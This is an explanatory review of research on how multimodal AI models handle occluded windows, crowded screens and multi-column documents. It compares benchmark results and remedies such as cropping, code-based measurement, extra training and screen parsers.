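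The dataset started with 585 screenshots of single windows from Windows programs, including browsers, office software and games. OmniParser drew boxes around the elements, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B described a few elements in each window. This produced 1,356 instructions, each with a box marking the correct place to click.

To make a desktop, a program places the target's window on the standard Windows 11 wallpaper, roughly where people tend to keep that kind of application. It then adds other windows at their original size, according to three settings:

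- the number of windows, up to 15
- the share of the target that stays visible, from 100% down to 30%
- how closely elements in the other windows resemble the target

For the third setting, the program compares the written descriptions of elements and prefers windows with the closest matches, so two windows on the screen may each have a "Login" button. The 30% limit comes from a manual inspection, which suggested that people also became inconsistent below it.

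### One difficulty at a time

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models that specialise in finding interface elements. UGround-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B kept scoring between 70% and 80% as the number of windows rose to 12. OS-Atlas-7B stayed at about 50%, and the older SeeClick stayed below 20%.

The stability is not very surprising, because the screen is always 2560 × 1440 pixels and the windows keep their size. An extra window covers wallpaper or other windows, so the model has more elements to rule out, but the target stays as sharp as before.

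For the occlusion test, Zhao and colleagues put only two windows on the screen and moved one over the target. Accuracy fell from above 75% to below 20% when 30% to 50% of the target remained visible. In one example, the instruction was to click "Paste" in a menu. Part of the word and half of the icon were visible, but UGround clicked a similar, fully visible icon elsewhere. The researchers conclude that models rely too much on complete visual features.

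Similar elements made almost no difference, but the test placed the look-alike windows behind the target's window, so a model could do well just by choosing whatever was in front. The researchers did this to separate similarity from occlusion, and they acknowledge that it may underestimate the difficulty. Look-alikes in the background can still mislead a model. Told to click the "Like" button of a video player in the foreground, UGround clicked an identical thumbs-up icon behind it.

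### All three at once

The researchers also combined the settings into five difficulty levels. The table shows the best model's score at each level and the results of a human check of the test items. The researchers plotted the level 1 scores on a chart without giving the numbers.

| Level | Windows | Share of target visible | Accurate boxes | Several valid targets | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
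| Single window | 1 | 100% | – | – | Above 80% |
| 1 | 2–4 | 100% | 99.0% | 4.6% | – |
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 98.4% | 7.2% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 97.4% | 9.4% | 43.9% |
| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 91.6% | 11.6% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | 79.6% | 15.4% | About 11% |

InfiGUI has the best published score for level 3, 44.9%, but that is an average of its scores in nine categories of program, which differ greatly in size. The percentages for each category imply that advanced tools, such as PowerShell, has only 21 instructions, while the largest category has 381. If every instruction counts equally, the two models are nearly tied, with UGround finding 595 of the 1,356 targets and InfiGUI 594. In advanced tools, InfiGUI scored 28.6% and UGround 14.3%, but the difference is only three targets, since InfiGUI found six and UGround found three.

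All three settings change from level to level, so the table alone can't show which one lowers the scores. The single-factor results suggest it is occlusion. With only two windows, the three best models scored below 20% when the target was mostly hidden. At level 5, which has the same degree of occlusion but at least eight more windows and more look-alikes, they scored between 7% and 11%. Most of the drop in scores therefore happens before the screen gets crowded, although crowding may then halve the remaining score.

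### Faulty boxes and missing people

At level 5, a fifth of the boxes were inaccurate, and 15.4% of the items had more than one valid target, of which only one counted as correct. These flaws lower the scores, but they can't explain the drop from level 2 to level 5. If the models lost every flawed item and no item had both flaws, the best score on the remaining items would be about 68% at level 2 and 17% at level 5. That is a drop of about 50 points, the same as in the published scores.

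Occlusion may explain the inaccurate boxes. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they trimmed each box to the visible part of its target. If they didn't, a click on the window covering the target could count as a hit, which would inflate the level 5 scores.

The bigger gap is that nobody measured how often people click the right place. Three people checked 100 items and approved 85% of the instructions, accepting only wording that fit exactly one element. This doesn't show how many targets they would have found at level 5. If about 15% of instructions are ambiguous, the models' scores above 80% on single windows may already be close to the practical maximum.

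People using a real desktop can also move the covering window, but the test shows a single still image and allows one click.

### Do stronger models cope better with occlusion?

Large commercial models probably do better on these desktops, judging by how much better they are at clicking in general. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-6 Astra found about five times as many targets as OS-Atlas-7B, the fourth-best model on these desktops. But the published results for these desktops don't include any large commercial models, and the other evidence measures something slightly different.

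*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models with people on 1,365 images in which objects partly hide one another. It found a significant gap that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning closed. The images came from a general collection of pictures, so the result may not carry over to windows, where a straight edge usually marks the overlap. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

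*RealGUINoise* (2026) tested how visual disturbances on the screen affect working agents. The disturbances reduced the task completion rate of Claude's computer-use agent by 6.6% relative to its undisturbed rate. The relative drops were 10.1% and 12.5% for two other agents that choose where to click by coordinates, and 62.5% for a phone agent called AppAgent. The paper treats these comparisons as exploratory because the agents differ in platform and in how they read the screen, as well as in the underlying model. A disturbance also might not cover the element the agent needs, and an agent that takes several steps can recover from a bad click.

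When the target is completely out of sight, agents often click a wrong element that is visible instead of looking for the right one, according to *Chart the Invisible* (2026). Marking the scrollable parts of the screen raised task completion by 27.6%. The error resembles UGround's mistake with "Paste", except that these agents could have revealed the target. For an agent that can scroll and move windows, noticing that something is hidden may matter more than recognising a button from a third of its pixels.

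### Crowded screens without overlap

Phone apps rarely have overlapping windows, but their screens can be very crowded. *SEE* (2026), a study of agents doing long phone tasks, identifies crowded screens and interruptions as the two main sources of failure. The models usually chose the right type of action, such as a tap, but applied it to the wrong element. Unlabeled icons and repeated designs were especially difficult.

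Some of those failures are arguably correct answers. In one example, the model tapped a "Food" entry on a screen with several "Food" icons, and the tap counted as wrong because the answer key listed a different one. This can happen more often on screens with more elements, so a measured effect of crowding partly reflects ambiguous instructions.

*PerceptionRubrics* tests how completely models can describe dense images. Its 1,038 images fall into seven kinds, including interfaces, documents and natural scenes. The model being tested describes each image, and a language model checks the description against a list of about ten facts. On average, four of the facts are mandatory, and a description that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the remaining facts it gets right.

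Interfaces were the lowest-scoring kind of image for 15 of the 25 models, fewer than the "almost all" stated in the paper's text. Six models did worst on logic puzzles, three on documents, and GPT-5.4 on creative images. The average score across all models was 43% on interfaces, 44% on logic puzzles and 61% on natural scenes.

| Model | Interfaces | Documents | Natural scenes | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
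| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 7.0% | 10.3% | 23.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8% | 60.2% | 68.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54.1% | 71.6% | 78.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 43.1% | 57.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 55.2% | 60.4% | 60.8% |

GPT-5.4 has the best interface score of all 25 models, although eight models beat it overall. GPT-5.5 did better on interfaces than on natural scenes, which suggests that crowded screens aren't hard for every model in the same way.

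The scoring rule makes the models' scores much lower than their accuracy on single facts. If a model gets each fact right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it passes four mandatory facts 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Its final score is then 59% (0.9⁵), about what GPT-5.5 got on interfaces. With six mandatory facts, the score would be 48%. The paper doesn't give the number of mandatory facts for each kind of image, so some of the difference in scores between interfaces and photographs could come from longer lists of mandatory facts. There is also no human score, and many people would surely leave something out when describing a full dashboard.

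### From one column to several

Documents allow a more gradual test of layout, because researchers can sort pages by number of columns. On a two-column page, a model should transcribe the whole left column before starting the right one. Researchers usually score this reading order by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the model's sequence of text blocks, then dividing by the length of the sequence, so 0 is perfect. If a page has two columns of four paragraphs each and a model reads straight across, correcting the order takes six changes. Dividing by the eight blocks gives an error of 0.75.

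Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. DocBench*, measured this on 4,514 pages from 312 books and other documents. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | One column | Two columns | Three columns | Mixed | Other layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.233 | 0.388 | 0.508 | 0.420 | 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.177 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.133 | 0.231 | 0.274 | 0.263 | 0.271 |
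| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.158 | 0.233 | 0.202 | 0.256 | 0.241 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.143 | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.226 | 0.222 |

The "mixed" results most likely cover pages that combine single-column and multi-column layouts. The paper labels them as pages with two or more columns, but GPT-5.5's error on them is higher than on both two-column and three-column pages, so it can't be an average of the two.

GPT-4o's error more than doubled between one-column and three-column pages, while GPT-5.5's rose by only a quarter. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on three columns than on two. GPT-5.5's error was 0.143 on one-column pages, where the reading order is usually obvious, so most of its errors probably have other causes, such as skipping text or dividing it into the wrong blocks.

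Yang and colleagues deliberately chose harder pages than usual, keeping documents on which three parsing systems disagreed. They write that these systems are distinct from the ones they tested, to avoid favouring any tested system, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is on both lists. On the more ordinary pages of *OmniDocBench* (2024), GPT-4o's error on a single column was 0.109, less than half as large. It rose to 0.204 with two columns, 0.254 with three and 0.426 on complex layouts, so accuracy also falls on easier pages as layouts get more complex.

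Current models seem to have more trouble with dense pages than with columns. Reference books were among the five worst subjects for all 12 systems that Yang and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5's transcription error was 0.79 on these books and 0.09 on fiction. Each subject has only six documents, so a few unusual books could have a large effect. Sending many pages at once also raised GPT-5.5's reading-order error on law and medical books, from about 0.16 with one page to 0.47 with 15, a much larger increase than any layout caused.

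Newspapers are an extreme case of a crowded layout. *MosaicDoc* (2025) scored how well models put whole paragraphs in order. On English pages, Gemini 2.5 scored 39.1 out of 100 on magazines and 8.3 on newspapers. The score combines precision, the share of the model's output that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model reproduces. From magazines to newspapers, precision fell from 86.5% to 74.7%, while recall fell from 25.3% to 4.4%. Most of what the model put in order was correct, and it failed mainly by leaving out or merging nearly everything else.

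Newer models still make reading-order errors. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 systems released up to September 2026 on generated pages, each shown as a clean image, a digitally degraded image and a recaptured image, such as a phone photo. Claude Opus 5 averaged 61.5 out of 100 for reading order across the three versions, Gemini 3.6 Flash 60.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.7. TeleOCR, a specialised parser, scored highest, at 75.1. The paper doesn't break these scores down by layout, so they don't show whether columns still cause trouble.

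None of these document tests has a human baseline. Yang and colleagues could supply one with little extra work, since two people annotated most of their pages and an adjudicator settled the differences. The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators disagreed about reading order, but that rate would show how low a model's error could reasonably go on pages this difficult.

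## What narrows the gap?

Letting a model crop and enlarge part of the screen has produced the largest measured gains. It raised GPT-5.5's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of clicking in professional software, from 74.8% to 87.9%, and some weaker models gained far more. GPT-6.1 Sol gained nothing, because it already hit nearly every target. Having the model write code, training it further or adding a separate screen parser can also help, but each leaves many mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on clicks, photographs and generated images, so applying the results to spacing and font weights on a page takes some inference.

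### Larger images

The simplest remedy is to send the model more of the original pixels. In the zoom experiments by Ge and colleagues, three open models answered 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. With a seventeenth of the pixels, they got 48% to 59% right. At full resolution, the two Qwen models got 79% to 84% right, a gain of at least 20 points from image size alone.

Enlarging an image seems to do little once a model receives the whole of it. *AdaGround* reports that when Qwen3-VL-8B was given whole screenshots at about 1.7 times their usual width and height, its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 0.4 points, well within the noise. The number of visual tokens more than doubled. Cropping the screenshot around the model's first guess, without enlarging anything, added 8.1 points, presumably because the crop left fewer wrong places to click.

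Giving a model a screenshot at full resolution doesn't guarantee that it can use every detail. In *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol received a screenshot at its original size and missed a 23-pixel icon called "Chip planner" in all three attempts. When the researchers enlarged the whole screenshot 1.5 times, the model hit the icon every time. This example involves only one icon.

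### Cropping and zooming

Fu and colleagues' method lets the model choose what to look at next. A text reader and an element detector first list what is on the screen and where. The model then picks a region, a program crops and enlarges it, and the model either picks a smaller region or clicks. A second call to the same model checks each step, and if it rejects one, the search starts again from the full screen.

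| Model | Direct click | With cropping | Screenshots tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.5% | 69.5% | 1,581 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.3% | 77.5% | 1,581 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% | 82.3% | 1,581 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 87.9% | 1,581 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 80% | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 95% | 100 |

Gemma's large gain comes partly from restoring lost resolution. The service that hosts it shrinks each screenshot to about 0.65 megapixels, less than a third of a full-HD screen, and the crops restore the missing pixels. The losses for the two GPT-6 models amount to one or two screenshots, which is consistent with no effect.

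Cropping accounted for most of GPT-5.5's improvement. On a sample of 300 screenshots, removing cropping lowered the score from 88.7% to 78.3%, while removing the checking step lowered it by only 1.7 points. Cropping also works better for models that reason about what they see. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V4.1 landed near the target about equally often on their first click, but DeepSeek, which reasons at length, gained 58 points from cropping, while Llama, which ran without reasoning, gained 27.

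Cropping can also remove information the model needs. In *AdaGround*, cropping around the first guess lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 3.5 points on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test whose typical target is about 85 pixels wide. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) reports 91.6% on the same test when its system always zoomed and 94.5% when it zoomed only if necessary. The method in *UI-Zoomer* (2026) also helped most on high-resolution screens and least on ordinary ones.

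Zooming in on the right place fixes only some of the errors. In *AdaGround*, giving Qwen3-VL-8B crops centred exactly on the correct element corrected 287 of its 787 misses on ScreenSpot-Pro but made 50 correct answers wrong. In practice, the model has to choose the region itself. The models in Ge and colleagues' study chose so poorly that 33% to 78% of the errors a well-placed zoom could fix remained under every treatment.

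A simple crop gives most of the accuracy gain of more elaborate zooming. One fixed crop raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 51.3% to 63.5% and increased the average time per screenshot from 4.7 to 7.3 seconds. The full *AdaGround* procedure, which tries two kinds of zoom and has the model compare the results, reached 66.2% but took 24.9 seconds.

Judging alignment limits how far a program can enlarge a crop, because both elements have to be in the same picture. Suppose two buttons sit at either end of a strip 600 pixels wide and 200 tall. An older Claude model accepts images up to 1,568 pixels wide, so a program can enlarge the strip 2.6 times, and a 4-pixel offset becomes about 10 pixels. If the buttons are 1,400 pixels apart, the program can enlarge the strip only 1.1 times. Cropping the buttons separately lets the program enlarge them much more but loses the offset, unless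 the program reports where each crop came from.

### Measuring the image with code

Code can avoid that problem. On a page with a plain background, a short program can find the top row of pixels in each button and subtract one row number from the other. The result would be exact however far apart the buttons are. The model still has to write the program and notice if the program has measured the wrong thing.

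The strongest evidence that this isn't an easy fix comes from ActiveVision, a benchmark designed to require repeated looking (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers*). It has 17 tasks with five images each. Some involve counting scattered items, such as the fields in an aerial photograph. Others involve following a path, such as a rope through its crossings, or comparing shapes in different parts of the image. A program drew each scene with random positions and curves, so the correct answer was known exactly. An image generator then turned the drawing into something like a photograph.

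Three people averaged 96.1%, with scores from 94.1% to 97.6%. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 got 9 of the 85 images right (10.6%) and none right on 11 of the 17 tasks. With reasoning switched off, it got 2 right, the same number as when it received the questions without the images. The highest setting gave seven more correct answers than no reasoning, at nearly 100 times the cost.

The researchers then let coding agents write and run their own image-analysis programs.

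| Who answered | Without tools | With code | Time per image with code | Cost per image with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 10.6% | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes | $2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (in Claude Code) | 2.4% | 24.7% | 14.7 minutes | $4.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 (in Claude Code) | 3.5% | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes | $7.63 |
| Three people | 96.1% | – | – | – |

The people took about 34 seconds per image. Code helped most with comparing shapes, where the agents scored 43% to 66%. It helped much less with following paths, where the GPT-5.5 agent solved 1 of the 25 images and the Fable 5 agent solved 10. No agent correctly counted the loops in any picture of tangled rope.

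Some programs failed because they misread the textures. One task was to count the enclosed regions in a network of strands laid on cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, the number of enclosed regions is

edges − junctions + 1.

The picture had 77 edges and 68 junctions, so the correct answer was 10. The agent's program missed some of both among the cobblestones. It counted 67 edges and 56 junctions, so the agent answered 12. The formula and arithmetic were correct, and the error came from the miscounts.

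Agents also missed such errors when they looked at the evidence. In a hedge maze, one program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor. The agent drew the resulting path over the maze, looked at it and reported that it never crossed a hedge. Zhang, Tao and colleagues conclude that a model needs good vision to check its own measurements, which is convincing for images like these.

ActiveVision probably understates how much code could help with alignment and spacing on a web page. It uses photographic textures partly because standard image-analysis programs struggle with them, whereas most buttons have straight, sharp edges. Code also worked best on ActiveVision's comparison tasks, which are the closest to judging two buttons. Text over a photograph, soft shadows and gradients would still cause some of the same difficulty.

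Making more tool calls doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested newer models on 161 questions about scientific images. All the models could run code and inspect the images, and a question counted as solved only if the model got it right in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%.

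Sonnet might have scored lower without its extra calls, and GPT-6.1 Sol might see well enough to need fewer. Artificial Analysis didn't publish scores without tools alongside these results, so we can't tell how much the tools helped any model.

Enlarging and measuring an image can lead a model to the right answer, but the model can also measure the wrong thing. In one question, the model had to read a protein's molecular weight from the height of a faint spot, number 22, in a small laboratory image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image four times and answered correctly, 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer after 18 turns of measuring, placing the spot at 48.7 kilodaltons and the printed label "22" at about 53. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, looked at 20 images and answered 50 to 70, apparently because it measured the label and its arrow instead of the spot. The equivalent mistake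 on a page would be to measure a button's shadow instead of its edge.

### Training on questions with checkable answers

Zooming and code add time to every question. Developers try to train the same ability into the model so that it can answer from a single look. This requires many questions about small details, with answers reliable enough to use for rewarding or correcting the model.

The method in *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) zooms in only during training. A strong model writes a question and its answer from a small crop of an image, where the detail is easy to see. A smaller model then learns to answer that question from the whole image. *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) applies a later version of the method to models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model's average over 25 benchmarks rose by about 5 points. The models were trained only on single images, but they also improved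 on tasks with several images and on finding screen elements.

Training on interface data gives larger gains on screens. In the ScreenSpot-Pro results that Fu and colleagues collected, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 49.9%, while MAI-UI-8B, a version trained on interface data, scored 65.7%. A larger Qwen3-VL model rose from 53.7% to 69.6% after similar training. These gains are about as large as those from cropping the image well, and they don't add time to each click.

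The gains from training and zooming add up to some extent, evidently because training does not provide everything that a closer look does. *Q-Zoom* (2026) reports that adding a zoom to two models already trained by the *Zooming without Zooming* method raised their scores by a further 6.6 and 5.2 points.

Perception training doesn't always carry over to new kinds of question. On Li and Peng's test, which uses pairs of photographs, three 7-billion-parameter models optimised for fine details averaged 35.6%, 42.9% and 48.8%, compared with 41.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size. When only a property such as colour or material had changed, the specialised models scored between 23.5% and 35.3%, and the general one scored 33.0%. The specialised training made no clear difference on these changes, which are the most relevant to web pages.

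### A separate screen parser

If a parser such as OmniParser first lists the screen's elements, the model can choose one from the list instead of working out the coordinates itself. In the results collected by Fu and colleagues, OmniParser V2 raised GPT-4o's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 0.8% to 39.5%. Much of that gain probably came from GPT-4o no longer having to give coordinates, which it did very badly. With the parser, it found 56.8% of the targets with text but only 11.6% of the icons, so the parser helped mainly with text.

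Stronger models gain less from a list of elements. When Fu and colleagues removed the list from their system but kept the cropping, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 14 points on the sample of 300 screenshots. GPT-5.5 lost only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

A parser can also keep the model from the right answer, because a model that may choose only from the parser's list can't click on anything the parser missed. Fu and colleagues show a toolbar in which Set-of-Mark, an older method of this kind, left out the button needed to follow the instruction. Their own system treats the list as a hint, so the model can still click elsewhere.

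A list of exact positions would be ideal for judging alignment and spacing, but a parser that works from pixels can be several pixels off, as OmniParser's coordinates for FullFront suggest. The browser is a better source for developers checking their own web pages, because it can report the position, size and font weight of every element. It doesn't help when only a picture is available, as with a design mock-up or a remote desktop.

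### What explains the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5?

None of these experiments explains the rise in scores on FullFront's real pages, from 58.2% for GPT-5 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 84.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues report it without giving a cause, and the cause isn't public.

Tools are an unlikely explanation, because the published prompt mentions no way to crop the image or run code. More reasoning is also unlikely to explain most of it, because extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 only a little on ActiveVision.

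Larger images are a more plausible way to narrow the gap, because both companies now let their models see images in more detail. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 accepts images of up to 10.24 megapixels without shrinking them, at least through Codex, the service they used. It would therefore receive a 3840 × 2160 screenshot at full size, while GPT-5 apparently worked from a much smaller copy in Jahin and Parvez's test. Anthropic allows Claude Opus 4.8 about three times as many visual tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

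But higher resolution probably isn't enough. Ge and colleagues gained 20 points or more by restoring 17 times as many pixels, far more than an ordinary page loses. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which is designed to use more visual tokens for larger images, scored only 62.8% on the same questions, although a hosting service may have shrunk its images.

Better training would explain why scores also rose on an unrelated benchmark. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), which has since added newer models, adapts tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-5.1 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.6%, but GPT-5.5 scored 55.9%. This jump makes it less likely that GPT-5.5 improved on FullFront merely because it had seen the questions before. The gains were also very uneven, with one subtest rising from 43.8% with GPT-5.2 to 90.6% with GPT-5.5 while another stayed at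 6%. That pattern fits training on particular skills better than a generally sharper image, but it doesn't rule out larger images as part of the cause.

The most likely explanation is a combination of larger images and more training on visual tasks, but how much each contributed is unknown. Outsiders could estimate the share due to image size by shrinking FullFront's pages to the size that GPT-5 received and giving them to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5's score fell to about 60%, image size would explain most of the rise. If it stayed above 80%, most of the rise would have to come from the model itself.
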